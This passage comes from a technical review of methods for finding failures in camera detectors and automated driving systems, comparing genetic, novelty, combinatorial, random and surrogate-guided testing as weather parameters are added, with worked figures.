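Covering every pair of parameter values may not be enough. For example, whether a raindrop hides a car depends at least on the drop's horizontal position, vertical position and radius. With ten values per parameter, a pairwise suite needs at least 100 tests and a three-way suite needs at least 1,000, which is twice Enki's budget. Like a grid, either suite can miss failures that occur between the chosen values.

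Combinatorial tests of any strength do not cover conditions left out of the input model. In Wotawa's braking study, one test ended safely on a dry road but in a crash on a wet one. A test suite that does not vary the road condition cannot reveal this difference.

### Two emergency brakes in Graz

Klück and colleagues compared genetic search, random sampling and combinatorial testing on two prototypes of an automatic emergency brake. They ran all tests in an industrial simulator and gave every method the same model of the scene, with one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. The model follows the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars.

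The researchers based the test budget on the pairwise suite, which had 978 tests. The genetic search rewarded a short time to collision. Each run started from 40 random scenes and lasted five generations, and six runs combined made a set about the size of the pairwise suite. The researchers made ten such sets for each brake, and ten random sets of 978 tests. When the pairwise suite missed one kind of crash, they added a three-way suite of 21,418 tests.

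They distinguished five kinds of crash: hitting the vehicle ahead, and hitting either of the two pedestrians with the front or the side of the car. The figures for genetic search and random sampling are means over the ten sets.

| Method | Tests | Failures, brake 1 | Failures, brake 2 | Kinds of crash, brake 1 | Kinds of crash, brake 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | about 970 | 198 | 397 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
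| Random sampling | 978 | 39 | 34 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Pairwise | 978 | 36 | 77 | 4 | 5 |
| Three-way | 21,418 | 1,851 | 1,898 | 5 | 5 |

Genetic search found about five times as many failures as random sampling for the first brake and nearly 12 times as many for the second, but hardly any more kinds of crash. For the first brake, 98% of the failures it found were collisions with the same pedestrian, who steps out from the right, sometimes from behind a parked car. The pairwise suite found more kinds of crash on the same budget, although it found one of the five kinds only once.

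Klück and colleagues conclude that combinatorial testing and search complement each other. They suggest that search may suit the development phase, when engineers want to find failures quickly, and that combinatorial testing may suit the final assessment. The three-way suite guarantees coverage only for combinations of three parameter values, so it could miss a crash that needs four particular values. Their claim that the suite is guaranteed to cover every type of crash is therefore too strong.

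The crash counts also suggest that the methods did not test the same mix of scenes. With the second brake, the front of the car hit the second pedestrian in 286 of the 21,418 three-way tests, or 1.3%. If the random tests had contained the same proportion of such scenes, about 130 of the 9,780 would have ended that way, but none did. All methods used the same parameters and constraints, so the difference must come from how each program fills in a scene. Klück and colleagues built the random suite by drawing each value separately and discarding invalid combinations, which can leave some kinds of scene badly underrepresented. The random start of the genetic search may have had a similar bias. The combinatorial suite may therefore have found more kinds of crash partly because of a weakness in this random generator rather than in random sampling in general.

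### Random testing in newer comparisons

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), the most useful recent comparison, tests random testing against five specialised tools. The researchers gave each method 12 hours on the same hardware and repeated every experiment five times. Fuzz testing means generating many inputs automatically, often by altering earlier ones, and watching for failures. The systems under test were agents trained by trial and error: one drives an underpowered car up a hill, one makes a two-legged robot walk over rough ground, and one drives in the CARLA simulator. To exclude impossible tasks, the researchers counted a crash only if a second, stronger agent managed the same situation.

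The table shows the mean number of distinct crashes found by random testing and by two of the tools. QDFuzz uses quality-diversity search, and MDPFuzz alters earlier tests with very little computation between tests.

| Task | Parameters varied | Random | QDFuzz | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 1 | 5,731 | 5,455 | 5,861 |
| Walking robot | 15 | 8,026 | 7,330 | 11,945 |
| Driving in CARLA | 63 | 157 | 195 | 291 |

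Random testing came second of the six methods on the two simpler tasks and fourth in CARLA. On the walking robot, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 1.8% of random tests, but QDFuzz completed only 132,000 tests in 12 hours, while random testing completed 445,000. When a simulated run takes a fraction of a second, the time a search spends choosing the next test can outweigh the benefit of a better choice. In CARLA, a run took about 18 seconds, so this overhead hardly mattered and all six methods completed roughly 2,000 tests.

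The CARLA results only weakly support Kang and colleagues' inference that guidance becomes critical in complex tasks. QDFuzz's five runs had a standard deviation of about 133 crashes, so its lead of 38 over random testing could easily be chance. MDPFuzz's lead of 134 is more persuasive, but its standard deviation was even higher, at about 160. Its crashes were also very similar to one another. When the researchers grouped crashes by how the vehicle moved, MDPFuzz's fell into 2 groups on average, compared with 6.2 for random testing.

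The failures in this comparison were also common. Before the experiment, the three agents failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random situations, although Kang and colleagues had picked agents with relatively low failure rates. About 4% of the random tests in Graz failed. At such rates, random sampling finds its first failure within about 100 runs. Neither study therefore provides much evidence about a system that fails in one context in 10,000, where a search could save the most runs.

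Results elsewhere are mixed. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) reports that, in a preliminary industrial case, its best method found an average of 93 distinct failing tests, compared with 28 for random search. That method combines NSGA-II with a learned classifier that steers it towards regions likely to fail, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to evolutionary search. The genetic search in Dynasto did not find significantly more failure patterns than random search.

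*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeats an earlier experiment in which a combination of reinforcement learning and many-objective search had beaten random testing. The replication did not confirm that result, but a redesigned learning agent, better suited to the task, did beat random testing. A published advantage over random sampling may therefore disappear in a new implementation, and a failure to beat it may be due more to the implementation than to the idea.

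### Enlil: filling three archives

Enlil, another tool from Langford's dissertation, gives the most detailed figures for weather on a camera. Its purpose is to collect examples from which a second network can learn to predict when a detector will fail. For this it needs similar numbers of examples of each kind of outcome, so Langford divided the outcomes into three categories:

- *object misdetection*: the weather lowers the detector's recall for all objects by more than 5%;
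- *pedestrian misdetection*: overall recall holds up better than that, but recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%;
- *successful detection*: every other case.

Enlil runs a separate evolutionary search for each category. Each search discards contexts outside its category and favours those that differ most from the ones already archived. Langford ran it for fog, lens flare, raindrops and falling rain, on the KITTI street photographs and a second public collection from the self-driving car company Waymo. The archives held 300, 600 or 1,200 contexts, with a third in each category.

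The random totals in the table are projections. Langford drew random contexts, counted how many fell into each category, and calculated how many draws would fill the rarest one. For example, random flares on the Waymo photographs fell into the three categories in the ratio 1 : 8 : 50. One in 59 caused object misdetection, so collecting 400 such flares would take about 23,600 draws, close to the published 24,233.

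| Condition and photographs | Enlil, archive of 300 | Random (projected) | Enlil, archive of 1,200 | Random (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, KITTI | 574 | 1,250 | 1,691 | 15,285 |
| Lens flare, KITTI | 500 | 1,810 | 1,431 | 6,286 |
| Raindrop, KITTI | 438 | 703 | 1,428 | 2,712 |
| Falling rain, KITTI | 610 | 2,457 | 1,581 | 8,581 |
| Fog, Waymo | 528 | 711 | 1,437 | 3,650 |
| Lens flare, Waymo | 482 | 6,667 | 1,409 | 24,233 |
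| Raindrop, Waymo | 481 | 2,566 | 1,421 | 8,103 |
| Falling rain, Waymo | 533 | 1,087 | 1,473 | 4,362 |

Random sampling needs between 1.3 and 17 times as many contexts as Enlil. The "over 10X" reduction cited in the dissertation comes from a single raindrop example in a plot. In the table, the raindrop ratios are 1.6 to 1.9 on KITTI and 5.3 to 5.7 on Waymo.

The fog figures for KITTI need particular caution. At the largest archive size, the random contexts had a ratio of 19 : 1 : 6, which implies about 10,400 draws instead of the published 15,285 and reduces Enlil's advantage from about ninefold to about sixfold. At the two smaller sizes, the ratios imply more draws than published. The projections for the other conditions agree much better with their ratios. Pedestrian misdetection was very rare in KITTI fog, so a few contexts more or less in the random sample can change the projection a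 lot.

Building a balanced archive is also a different goal from finding failures. Of the 21 random rain contexts on KITTI, 19 caused object misdetection, so a tester who wanted 400 of those would need only about 440 random draws. Random sampling rarely produced rain mild enough to leave overall recall nearly intact but still hide some pedestrians. This is a narrow band between harmless and harmful weather, and a search can approach it by making the rain a little heavier or lighter. Enlil's large savings therefore fit the explanation that evolutionary search benefits when behaviour changes gradually.

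Enlil needed 810 candidates to build an archive of 600 raindrop contexts on KITTI and 1,428 to build one of 1,200, so the second 600 contexts took only about 618 more. Most of the wasted candidates seem to come early, before the search has found each category. But if nearly every new candidate enters the archive, the search can't be very selective about how much each differs from the rest. An independent random sample of the same size might contain fewer near-copies, which candidate counts don't measure.

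### What the evaluation count leaves out

Tuning a genetic search can take far longer than the search itself. Random sampling needs only the parameter ranges, but a genetic search also needs a population size, a crossover method, a mutation rate and a fitness formula. Arif and colleagues tried 64 combinations of three settings, with ten random starts for each benchmark and fidelity measure, which came to 5,120 runs. They could look up every score because they had already tested the whole grid. A tester without those scores would have to run the evaluations, and trying 64 combinations ten times each on one detector, at 500 one-minute evaluations per run, would take 222 days.

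Few testers would go that far, but somebody else's settings may work less well on a new problem. In *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, the weight strongly affected how often a run exposed a failure, and the researchers found the best value for each problem only after running the alternatives. Klück and colleagues chose their crossover and mutation rates from initial trial runs, but did not count those runs in their comparison of test counts.

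Evolutionary search needs repeated runs, which add to the number of tests, because results vary widely from one run to the next. For the second emergency brake in Graz, the number of failures ranged from 109 to 661 across ten sets of nearly the same size. Random sampling also varied, from 18 to 49 failures, but ten random samples of 978 tests can be pooled into one sample of 9,780 with no loss. Ten short evolutionary runs are not equivalent to one long run, because each starts again from random contexts and can't build on what the others found.

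Evolutionary search is also harder to run in parallel, because a new generation cannot start until the program has scored the previous one. With a population of ten and one minute per evaluation, Enki's 50 generations take 50 minutes on ten machines. They still take 50 minutes on 100 machines, because only ten contexts are ready to run at any time. In that time, 100 machines could run 5,000 random contexts, which have a 99.3% chance of hitting a failure region that covers 0.1% of the space. They could run the whole grid of 10,000 raindrops in 100 minutes. With 500 machines, the grid would take 20 minutes and finish before the search, although the computing bill would still be 20 times higher.

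Larger populations can use more machines in parallel, but on a fixed budget they leave fewer generations for improvement. The search's bookkeeping time is also not always negligible. Langford found that, on a single workstation, generating contexts with Enlil took about an hour longer per trial than random sampling.

A tester can limit this effort by starting with about 300 random contexts, all run in parallel. If failures take up at least 1% of the space, the batch has at least a 95% chance of including one, and an evolutionary search may be unnecessary. If none of them fail, the contexts with the worst scores can serve as the search's first parents, so little of the work is wasted.

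## What happens as sources of uncertainty are added

A search over raindrops varies four numbers. On a real road, a raindrop may coincide with fog, low sun, falling rain and worn brakes, each of which adds more numbers. Evolutionary search usually gets harder as these accumulate, for several unrelated reasons. A tester who knows which reason applies can sometimes avoid the difficulty, because part of it comes from settings and rewards that suited a smaller problem.

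### More combinations than separate searches can cover

If each of m phenomena can be present or absent, there are 2^m − 1 combinations with at least one present. Four phenomena give 15 combinations and ten give 1,023. If a tester runs a separate search of 500 one-minute evaluations for each combination, covering four phenomena takes just over five days and covering ten takes almost a year. Searching only the 45 pairs among ten phenomena takes about 16 days, but it misses every failure that needs at least three of them.

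Each combination also contains many settings. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), a rear-end collision with only four parameters has over 60,000 concrete scenarios before weather is added. Langford's 17 weather parameters, with ten values each, give 10¹⁷ settings.

These totals rule out testing a full grid, but the number of random samples needed to find a failure depends only on the share of the context space where the system fails. If a detector's failures depend only on the raindrop, adding fog and flare leaves that share unchanged. The share shrinks when a failure needs several conditions at once.

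Some recent tools avoid combinations. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes a framework for testing driver-assistance systems in which each test has one type of disturbance at one intensity. Its search varies four numbers: the number of turns in the road, their average curvature, the type of disturbance and its intensity. The framework ranks the types by how strongly they affect driving, so that neighbouring types have similar effects and a small mutation changes the effect only slightly. Using one type per test keeps the search manageable, but it can't find a failure that needs fog and a raindrop together. Ranking all 1,023 combinations of ten types would also take far more test runs than ranking the ten types alone.

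### Failures that need several conditions at once

Suppose a detector misses a cyclist only when k parameters each lie in a particular tenth of their range. The failure region is then 1/10^k of the context space, so each additional parameter makes a random sample ten times less likely to hit it. The last column of the table shows how an idealised search could perform with a genome of 17 numbers.

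| Parameters that must be right | Share of the space that fails | Chance of a failure in 500 random runs | Average random runs to the first failure | Average runs of the idealised search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 99.3% | 100 | 255 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 39.4% | 1,000 | 312 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4.9% | 10,000 | 354 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 100,000 | 388 |

The idealised search keeps one context. In each run it picks one of the 17 numbers at random, gives it a new random value, and undoes the change if the score falls. When j of the needed numbers are still wrong, a run corrects one of them with probability (j/17) × (1/10), so the next correction takes 170/j runs on average. For k = 5, the search takes an average of 170 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 388 runs in total. Random sampling is faster when only two numbers matter.

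The large savings for four and five parameters depend on a *partial signal*, which means the score has to improve each time one more number is right. A detector's confidence can provide this signal. If thick fog lowers its confidence in the cyclist from 0.9 to 0.7, and low sun lowers it further to 0.5, the search can build on both changes before the detector misses anyone. A pass-or-fail score doesn't improve until all five numbers are right.

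Many real cases probably lie in between. If the score improves only once four of the five numbers are right, 0.046% of random contexts show any improvement. Evolution can't help until a run finds one of these contexts, and 500 random runs have a 21% chance of doing so.

Partial signals can also mislead the search. Fog dims the sun, so adding a little fog to a context with dangerous glare may make the cyclist easier to detect, although thicker fog would hide the cyclist. The reward is then deceptive, as it is with the traffic jam in a search for small gaps.

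*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that search-based methods are approximate and cannot guarantee finding the most critical scenarios. This limit matters more with each added condition. If the only failure needs five exact settings and the score doesn't improve when only some of them are right, about 99.5% of searches with 500 runs will find nothing, so an empty result is very weak evidence that the failure doesn't exist.

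### Mutation and crossover in a longer genome

Enki's mutation rate of 14% applies to each number separately, so a longer genome changes in more places at once.

| Numbers in the genome | Children with no mutation | Children with one | Children with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (raindrop) | 55% | 36% | 10% |
| 6 (raindrop, brightness and contrast) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 17 (fog, flare, raindrop and falling rain) | 8% | 21% | 71% |

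Whether this harms the search depends on which numbers affect the detector. If only the raindrop does, mutations in the other 13 numbers don't change what the program measures. If all 17 numbers matter, a child that gains a better-placed drop often gets worse fog in the same step. Its score reflects only the combined effect, so the search may discard the better drop.

Lowering the mutation rate to about 3.5% would again leave 55% of the children's 17-number genomes without a mutation, but only trial runs can show whether this rate is best for the new problem.

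The population may also be too small. Crossover can only recombine values that some parent already has. For any one parameter, ten random contexts have a 65% chance of including a value in the required tenth of the range. For five parameters, the chance that the population includes all the required values is only 0.65⁵, or 12%, and mutation has to supply any that are missing. With 30 contexts, the chance rises to about 80%, but each generation takes three times as many evaluations.

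Single-point crossover also works poorly on a long genome. If the 17 numbers are ordered fog, flare, raindrop and falling rain, only three of the 16 possible cuts fall between two phenomena. The other 13 split a phenomenon, so the child gets part of it from each parent. Mixing two raindrops this way can produce a useful new one, but it can also separate a position and size that worked together. A single cut also can't combine the fog and falling rain of one parent with the flare and raindrop of the other.

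### When every context seems equally new

Novelty search relies on distances, and distances become less informative when they have many independent components. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved this for a broad class of data. Let d be the distance from a new point to a randomly drawn existing one. For a fixed number of existing points, suppose that as the number of components grows

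Var(d^p) / (E[d^p])² → 0

for some constant p above zero. In words, the variation in distance becomes negligible compared with the average distance. Then for every ε > 0, however small, the probability that the farthest point is at most (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest approaches 1.

As components are added, the distances between random points vary less relative to their size, because a squared distance is a sum with one term per component. When the terms are independent, large and small ones tend to balance out, more reliably the more terms there are. If every component is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the typical distance between two random points is about √(m/6) for m components, which gives 0.8 for 4 components, 1.7 for 17 and 4.1 for 100. The standard deviation of the distance stays at about 0.24, which is roughly 30% of the typical distance with 4 components and 6% with 100.

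Beyer and colleagues also simulated the effect with a million random points. With one component, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. With ten components, this ratio was about a million times smaller, and with 20 it was about 4. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives an example with 50 components and 10,000 points, in which the median distance to the nearest neighbour was 1.97 and the average distance between two points was 2.87. When distances are this similar, a little noise is likely to change which points are nearest, according to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025).

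Enki's archive holds only 50 points, so the contrast between near and far points is low to begin with. By a rough calculation, the farthest of 50 random points is about five times as far away as the nearest when there are four components, and about twice as far when there are 17.

However, Enki compares behaviour vectors, not genomes, and adding fog lengthens only the genome. The effect therefore applies more directly to methods that reward distance between contexts, such as INDAGO-Nexus, than to methods that reward distance between behaviours. *BR-NS* notes that most behaviour spaces in novelty search have had fewer than eight dimensions, which is below the range where Beyer and colleagues saw the contrast disappear.

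Enki's vector is much longer because it includes an entry for every neuron, but length alone doesn't determine how much contrast distances lose. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that distances lose contrast more slowly when the components depend on one another. Beyer and colleagues show that dependence doesn't always preserve contrast. In one of their simulations, every component was correlated with every other, and the contrast faded almost as fast as with independent components. It survived when only two underlying quantities determined all the components.

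A raindrop search resembles that last case. With the photographs fixed, four numbers determine the behaviour vector, however many neurons it covers. If behaviour changes smoothly with the drop, the possible vectors lie on a surface with at most four dimensions. For a search over 17 weather parameters, the surface could have up to 17 dimensions, so adding phenomena can weaken the novelty score even though the vector stays the same length. But neurons switch on and off abruptly, so the real effect could be larger or smaller than expected from the number of parameters.

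*The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives another reason to think novelty scores may still be useful under added uncertainty, because nearest neighbours can remain correct even when noise dominates the distances. A tester can check whether they do by evaluating the same contexts on two different samples of photographs. If each context's three nearest neighbours are mostly the same both times, the novelty score probably reflects real differences between contexts rather than noise.

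Adding weather effects may also worsen the imbalance between Enki's long activation pattern and its few F-scores, because the network's activations can then change in more ways that don't affect its outputs. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can perform poorly when the behaviour space is vast or has dimensions unrelated to the task.

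### More objectives than dominance can sort

A tester who adds phenomena may also add objectives, such as separate fidelity scores for fog and rain. Pareto dominance then becomes a poor way to choose parents, because one candidate dominates another less often. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) derive the probability of dominance for two random candidates with M independent objectives and no ties. Each candidate has a 1/2 chance of being better on any one objective, so it has a 1/2^M chance of being better on all of them. Either candidate could be the dominant one, so the chance that one dominates the other is twice this, or 2^(1−M).

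They also measured how many candidates in random populations of ten had no other candidate dominating them, using artificial test problems.

| Objectives | Chance that one of two candidates dominates the other | Share of a population of ten that nothing dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | about 30% |
| 3 | 25% | about 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | over 70% |
| 6 | 3.1% | over 90% |
| 10 | 0.2% | over 90% |

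With six objectives, NSGA-II would put nearly the whole population in the first front. It would then choose among the contexts by crowding distance, which favours those with unusual scores whether or not they are dangerous. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (Corne and Knowles, 2009) describes this as one of the main suspected reasons popular algorithms scale poorly to five or more objectives.

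Crossover may also become less effective. In the test problems of Allmendinger and colleagues, the best trade-offs resembled one another when there were few objectives, but were as different as random candidates when there were more than 13. Two good parents then had little in common to pass on.

Adding phenomena does not by itself cause any of this. A search that rewards damage and overall fidelity has two objectives whether it varies one phenomenon or ten, and Enki has a single novelty score. The formula also assumes that the objectives are independent. The search in PerturbationDrive has four objectives, but two of them are the average and the maximum distance by which the car strays from its path. These tend to rise together, so one context should dominate another more often than the 12.5% of cases the formula predicts. Fidelity usually falls as damage rises, which makes dominance rarer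 than the formula predicts.

### When nearly everything fails

Adding phenomena makes some failures rarer but can make failure in general too common. Suppose each phenomenon ruins the picture in 20% of its settings, independently of the others. With m phenomena present, at least one ruins the picture in 1 − 0.8^m of contexts, which is 20% for one phenomenon, 59% for four and 89% for ten.

Developers learn little from such failures. A system given a black image with a raindrop on it fails because the image is black, wherever the drop is. Such failures also leave evolutionary search with little advantage over random sampling. Failures that require an unusual combination of conditions still exist, but a search that rewards damage does not favor them over the trivial ones.

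Ranges that are reasonable for one phenomenon may therefore be too wide when several are combined. Most of Langford's random rain contexts on KITTI caused object misdetection even without fog or flare. A tester studying rain and fog together would have to start with lighter rain.

### What the experiments show

Enki's results are the most direct evidence of how adding sources of uncertainty affects camera tests with weather. The combined condition included brightness (one parameter), contrast (one) and a raindrop (four), for six parameters in total. On KITTI, Enki's lead over DeepTest was 7.4 to 9.7 percentage points in the single conditions but only 1.0 in the combined one. There was no similar drop in its lead over random contexts or in its results on CIFAR-10.

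Enki's lead over random contexts on KITTI did not shrink in the combined condition as its lead over DeepTest did, which suggests that six parameters were not too many for it. DeepTest did better in this condition, the only one in which its KITTI pictures were harder than random ones. Having more effects to fit to each photograph may have helped DeepTest more than it helped Enki, which has to find contexts that work across all the photographs.

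The result suggests that Enki's advantage is limited when conditions are combined. It can't show that evolutionary search becomes less effective as parameters are added, because the combined condition also changed which effects were present and how badly they could degrade an image. The KITTI figure comes from about four trials on one network, and six parameters is still a small number.

Recent studies that vary the number of parameters add indirect evidence. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares guided search with random sampling on problems with two, three and four parameters. The guided search, which is not evolutionary, repeatedly splits the context space into regions and runs more tests in those that look hazardous or are barely explored. The three-parameter problem is a simulated car cutting in, and the other two are mathematical formulas that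 stand in for a driving system. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the tests predict which contexts are hazardous and penalises missed hazards more than false alarms.

| Parameters | Tests | Random sampling | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 0.829 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 2,750 | 0.855 | 0.947 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 0.029 | 0.962 |

Random sampling did badly with four parameters because the failure regions had become tiny. In both formulas, a context fails if it lies within about two units of certain points, in a space 40 units wide in every dimension. These regions cover about 1.6% of the space with two parameters. With four, Wu and colleagues put the share at 0.004%, although their formula gives about 0.012%. On average, 30,000 random tests would hit between one and four failing contexts, depending on which figure is used.

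The guided search kept its high score, but it used 33 times as many tests as in the two-parameter case. The formulas also rise smoothly towards each failure region, which gives the search a partial signal that a real detector may not provide. The experiment therefore supports the explanation of when guidance helps, but provides little evidence about how often real systems meet those conditions.

Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, add parameters to tests of a motion planner and report that their method needs 10 to 100 times fewer runs than a full grid. The method fits a surrogate model after each run and uses it to choose the next one. Comparison with a grid is a poor measure of how well the method handles added parameters. If each new parameter multiplies the size of the grid by ten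 and doubles the number of runs the method needs, the reported advantage grows fivefold even though the method needs more runs than before.

An example from plasma physics suggests that surrogates can have more trouble than evolution as parameters are added. *Global Optimization of Beam Profiles for Suppressing the Bump-On-Tail Instability* (2026) compares Bayesian optimisation, the kind of method that Awasthi and colleagues use, with differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. With two parameters, Bayesian optimisation found the same solution as differential evolution using somewhat more computation, but with six it found nothing close to as good. The comparison used four or five runs per case, and its rough six-parameter landscape may not resemble that of a driving test.

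In the fuzz-testing comparison by Kang and colleagues, MDPFuzz's advantage over random testing instead grew with the number of parameters. It found 2% more distinct crashes with one parameter, 49% more with 15 and 85% more with 63. But each number of parameters comes from a different task, and in the simpler tasks the time spent choosing tests put some of the tools at a disadvantage.

A cleaner experiment would keep the detector and photographs fixed, add one phenomenon at a time, and give random sampling the same number of evaluations at every step. It would also need a control in which the extra parameters do nothing. If the search slowed down in the control too, the longer genome would be the cause. A slowdown only with real phenomena would come from changes in the failures themselves.

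### Finding which condition caused a failure

In an invented example, a detector fails if it finds less than 60% of the objects in a set of photographs. When it fails in a context with four phenomena, the developers don't know what to fix. They can find out by removing one phenomenon at a time and rerunning the detector on the same photographs.

| Conditions present | Objects found | Result |
|---|---|---|
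| None | 88% | Pass |
| Fog, flare, raindrop and falling rain | 41% | Fail |
| All except fog | 79% | Pass |
| All except the raindrop | 74% | Pass |
| All except flare | 44% | Fail |
| All except falling rain | 43% | Fail |
| Fog and raindrop only | 47% | Fail |

Removing either the fog or the raindrop makes the failure disappear, so it needs both. The last run confirms that the two are enough to cause it. Developers who had only looked at the picture might have blamed the flare, which is easier to see.

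Removing one condition at a time does not reveal the cause of a failure when two conditions are each sufficient. If the fog and the raindrop would each defeat the detector alone, it still fails when either is removed, so no condition appears to matter. The tester can instead remove conditions cumulatively, taking away the flare, leaving it out if the detector still fails, then taking away the fog, and so on. This ends with a small set of conditions that still causes the failure. Repeating the process in a different order may reveal the other cause.

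Conditions can also offset each other. Removing fog may expose glare it was dimming, so the detector misses a different object. The tester should check which objects the detector misses, as well as whether it fails. Some parameters, such as the direction of the sun, have no "off" setting, so the tester has to choose a harmless value to compare with. In closed-loop simulation, the same context can end differently on a second run, so the tester also has to run the simulation several times for each removal.

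With ten phenomena, removing each in turn takes ten evaluations per failure. If all 50 contexts in an archive like Enki's were failures, explaining them this way would take 500 evaluations, as many as the search that found them. Trying every combination of phenomena would take 1,023 further evaluations per context.

Wu and colleagues propose reducing this work by analysing only one failure from each connected region of the context space, because they argue that failures in the same region have the same cause. As evidence, they compare the two failures that were farthest apart in one region of their cut-in scenario. In both, the car under test started braking only when the other car had almost finished changing lanes. One pair from a three-parameter problem is weak evidence for a general rule, and regions with different causes can merge when failures are common. Testing two or three widely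 separated failures from each region would catch some of these merged regions and still take far fewer runs than testing every failure.

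## Keeping the search affordable as the space grows

A tester who wants to search 17 parameters instead of four can rarely run many more simulations. Researchers have therefore tried to shorten the genome, skip runs whose outcome they can predict, or guide the search better. Each method relies on an assumption about how the system fails, so the search may miss failures that don't fit that assumption.

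### Dropping parameters that have little effect

*Parameter screening* measures how much each parameter affects the score, so that the tester can remove the weak ones before the search starts. A common design, a form of the Morris method, works as follows:

1. The program draws a random context and runs the system in it.
2. It gives one parameter a new value, runs the system again and records how much the score changed. It goes on to the next parameter, keeping the earlier changes, until it has changed every parameter once.
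3. It repeats this from several other random contexts.
4. It averages the size of the changes for each parameter. The tester fixes the parameters with the smallest averages at harmless values and searches the rest.

With 17 parameters and ten starting contexts, screening takes 10 × 18 = 180 runs. The idealised search in the previous section needed 388 runs on average to get five of 17 numbers right. If screening leaves only those five, the search needs 50 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 114 runs, or 294 including screening.

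This saving requires a score that responds to each parameter separately. Suppose the score is just pass or fail, and the detector fails only when fog density is in its top tenth and a raindrop is in one particular tenth of the image width. Changing the fog changes the score only if the raindrop is in place (a 10% chance) and the fog moves into or out of its top tenth (an 18% chance). Across ten starting contexts, fog appears to have no effect (1 − 0.10 × 0.18)¹⁰ ≈ 83% of the time, and the tester would probably drop it. If dropped parameters vary at random during the search instead of staying fixed, the search can still find such failures, but the scores are noisier.

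Screening can also mislead when the fault is that the system fails to respond to a condition. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested InterFuser, a driving system that combines cameras with laser scanning, for cases where a change in fog or rain altered its steering angle by more than one degree. Three search methods, each with ten runs of 200 simulations, found none, so a tester could reasonably leave fog and rain out of a search for steering faults. But the team also expected the car to slow down by at least 20% when rain or darkness set in, and found cases where it didn't. If a car fails to slow down in rain, rain has little influence on its speed, and screening would remove the parameter that reveals the fault.

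### Predicting outcomes before simulating

A surrogate model, like the one in INDAGO, saves simulation runs by predicting their outcomes. The tester first simulates a batch of contexts and trains the model on the results. The program then generates thousands of candidate contexts, and the model predicts a score for each. The tester simulates the candidates predicted to be most dangerous, along with some whose outcome is uncertain, for example because several models trained on the same runs disagree. The tester then adds the new results to the training data and repeats the cycle.

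Early work used neural networks in this way to test driver-assistance systems. In 2022, Haq and colleagues introduced SAMOTA, which combined surrogates with a search over many safety objectives. According to Yousefizadeh and colleagues, SAMOTA found safety violations faster by replacing some simulations with predictions.

The following budget is invented. A tester can afford 500 simulated drives, and the car fails in 1% of contexts, so 500 random drives would find about five failures. With a surrogate, the tester could divide the drives like this:

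| Use of the budget | Drives | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random contexts to train the surrogate | 200 | 2 |
| Candidates that the surrogate expects to fail | 250 | 33 |
| Candidates that the surrogate expects to pass | 50 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **500** | **35** |

The program generates 10,000 candidates, of which 100 would make the car fail. The surrogate correctly flags 60 of these and wrongly flags 396 (4%) of the 9,900 safe ones. About 13% of the 456 flagged candidates are real failures, so testing 250 of them in drives finds about 33 failures.

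The surrogate increases the number of failures found sevenfold, but it also rejects 40 candidates that would fail. If these *false negatives* share a cause, such as glare, the tester may never learn about that cause. They make up only 0.42% of the rejected candidates, so the 50 drives used to check rejected candidates have a 19% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take over 700 drives, which is more than the whole budget.

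The training batch also contains only about two failures, too few for a model to learn what failures look like. The surrogate should therefore predict a graded score, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle. Adding parameters makes this harder because the same 200 drives have to cover a larger space.

*Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) compares tools for testing a drone that has to fly past box-shaped obstacles. One of them, AmbieGen, uses a path planner to calculate a route around the boxes, which takes little compute, and simulates only layouts where that route is long enough. With 200 simulated flights, it found roughly three times as many failures as an ordinary genetic algorithm and nearly eight times as many as random sampling. Each flight takes four to five minutes to simulate, so 200 flights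 take 13 to 17 hours. However, AmbieGen misses layouts that leave a short, easy route but still make the drone fail.

Newer surrogates learn from near misses. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, train a model to predict how dangerous another road user will be from five numbers that describe its starting position: its distance ahead of the car, its distance to the side, the sine and cosine of its relative direction, and how much it overlaps the car's lane. After each drive, they take the five frames around the moment when that road user came closest. In each frame they compute three cues between 0 and 1, for distance, relative heading and closing speed. The label is

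hazard = 1 − the product of (1 − cue) over all 15 cues

These labels let the model learn even when no drive ends in a crash. But the product of 15 factors shrinks quickly. If every cue is 0.2, the hazard is already 1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 0.96, so the model may not distinguish a moderately close pass from a collision well unless the scaling keeps the cues small. The model also assesses each road user separately, so it can't represent a layout in which a parked van is dangerous only because it hides a cyclist.

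### Searching a learned encoding

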